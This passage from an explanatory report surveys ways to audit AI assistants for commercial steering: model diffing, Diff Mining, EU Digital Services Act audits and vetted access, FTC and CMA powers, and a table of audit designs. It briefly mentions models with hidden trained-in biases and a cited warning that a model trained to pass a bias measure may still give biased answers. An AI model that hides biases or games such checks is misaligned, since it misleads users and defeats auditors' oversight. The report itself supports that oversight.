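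The auditor needs the earlier version's weights and the suspect model's full output probabilities, which a chat website doesn't provide. The earlier version must also be free of the preference, because otherwise there is no difference to copy. The comparison could fail if the provider has favoured a brand since its first model or trained the new one from scratch. The method is more practical for a travel agency that hires a contractor to adapt an open-weight model, because the agency can download the original and compare it with the contractor's version.

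*Diff Mining* needs the same two versions but no add-on. Kocher and colleagues run both over ordinary web text and count the words that the newer version rates as more likely. For example, a model trained on documents about baking might rate "cake" as more likely even in a text about something else. For models with hidden biases, the lists contained clues to over a third of the biases. An auditor could look for brand names in such a list before deciding which products to test.

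Most differences between versions have nothing to do with steering. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared the preview and stable releases of a Gemini model and found undocumented differences in formatting, such as more tables and headings in the preview. The auditor still has to find out whether a change affects recommendations and whether it harms users. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measures changes in a model's internal activity without needing a direct ancestor. But the paper warns that a model trained to score well on its measure might still give equally biased answers.

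### Who can demand access in the European Union

The EU has the most detailed rules on access. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, imposes extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

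The act published by the Council of the European Union requires the company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Auditors can't accept fees that depend on the result, and they can't have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months.

These audits assess whether the company meets its duties under the act, including the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues count risks to online shoppers among these. But an auditor could find OpenAI's risk assessment adequate without testing whether its assistant recommends overpriced kettles. A positive audit opinion therefore won't show that the assistant's answers are free of steering.

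The European Commission has stronger powers. It can inspect a company's offices, order it to keep documents, and demand access to its databases and algorithms and explanations of how they work. It can also appoint outside experts. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. These powers would be well suited to inspecting instructions, ranking code and contracts.

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can apply for data. They can ask the company for publicly accessible data, or apply to become vetted researchers and request data that the public can't see. OpenAI files its reports under the act through an Irish company, so requests for vetted access would probably go through the Irish regulator.

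The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) says vetted researchers can request, for example, data used to personalise recommendations, advertising prices and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a service to different users. Commercial secrecy doesn't automatically justify refusing a request, but it can lead to stricter conditions, such as working inside a secure system. If OpenAI has already tested how ads affect its users, researchers could ask for the results, but that access wouldn't let them order a new experiment. It is unclear whether they could obtain model weights this way.

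The act also requires a public ad database that shows who paid for each ad, when it ran, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. Outside auditors could use the dates in their before-and-after comparisons of advertisers. The database needn't include how much the advertiser paid, and it won't cover unpaid recommendations.

Nobody yet knows how much of ChatGPT these rules cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reports that they should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. By the same reasoning, they might cover phone recommendations that ChatGPT bases on a web search but not those it gives without searching.

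Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a "related system". They note that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. But researchers may still struggle to get access in practice. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes significant legal, technical and organisational barriers.

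### The United States and Britain

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, and Section 6(b) of its founding law lets it order companies to answer detailed questions without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power to question OpenAI, Google's parent company Alphabet and five others about chatbots that act as companions. It could ask similar questions about commissions and ranking, but the law doesn't require yearly audits or give outside researchers access.

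Britain comes closer to letting a regulator order a live experiment. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can require a company with "strategic market status" to carry out a specified test or change its usual conduct for some users. This status is for companies with entrenched power in a digital market, and Google received it for general search in October 2025. The decision covered AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not the Gemini assistant or other companies' assistants such as ChatGPT.

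### Matching the audit to the steering

Outside audits are cheap enough to run all the time, and a suspicious result can help a regulator decide when to demand access. But a regulator that waits for a suspicious result would miss steering aimed at a few users, so some inside audits should happen at random. The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Access | Steering it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
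|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated queries from new accounts | Outside | A moderate change in how often a brand appears | Small changes, and steering based on a user's history | Thousands of replies per period |
| Identical pages with the names swapped | Outside | Placement or warnings that depend on the brand's name | Products that the assistant leaves out | Writing matched pages |
| Volunteer panel | Outside | Steering based on personal history | Rare topics | Recruiting volunteers and protecting their data |
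| Advertisers before and after they start paying | Outside | Favours that begin with payments | Favours for the provider's own products | Months of saved replies |
| Shuffled options for real users | Inside | Choices changed by placement | Persuasion, unless the wording also varies | Consent |
| No commercial signals for some users | Inside | Placement, persuasion or omissions caused by payments | Preferences already in the model | Later surveys, and lost revenue if ads also stop |
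| Inspection of records | Inside | Explicit instructions and commissions in ranking code | Unwritten plans and preferences from training text | Expert time |
| Old requests run again without sponsors | Inside | Changes in wording, order or omissions | Effects on what people buy | Computing and stored search results |
| Comparison with an earlier model | Inside | Preferences added in later training | Preferences in both versions, and steering through instructions | Old weights and specialist work |
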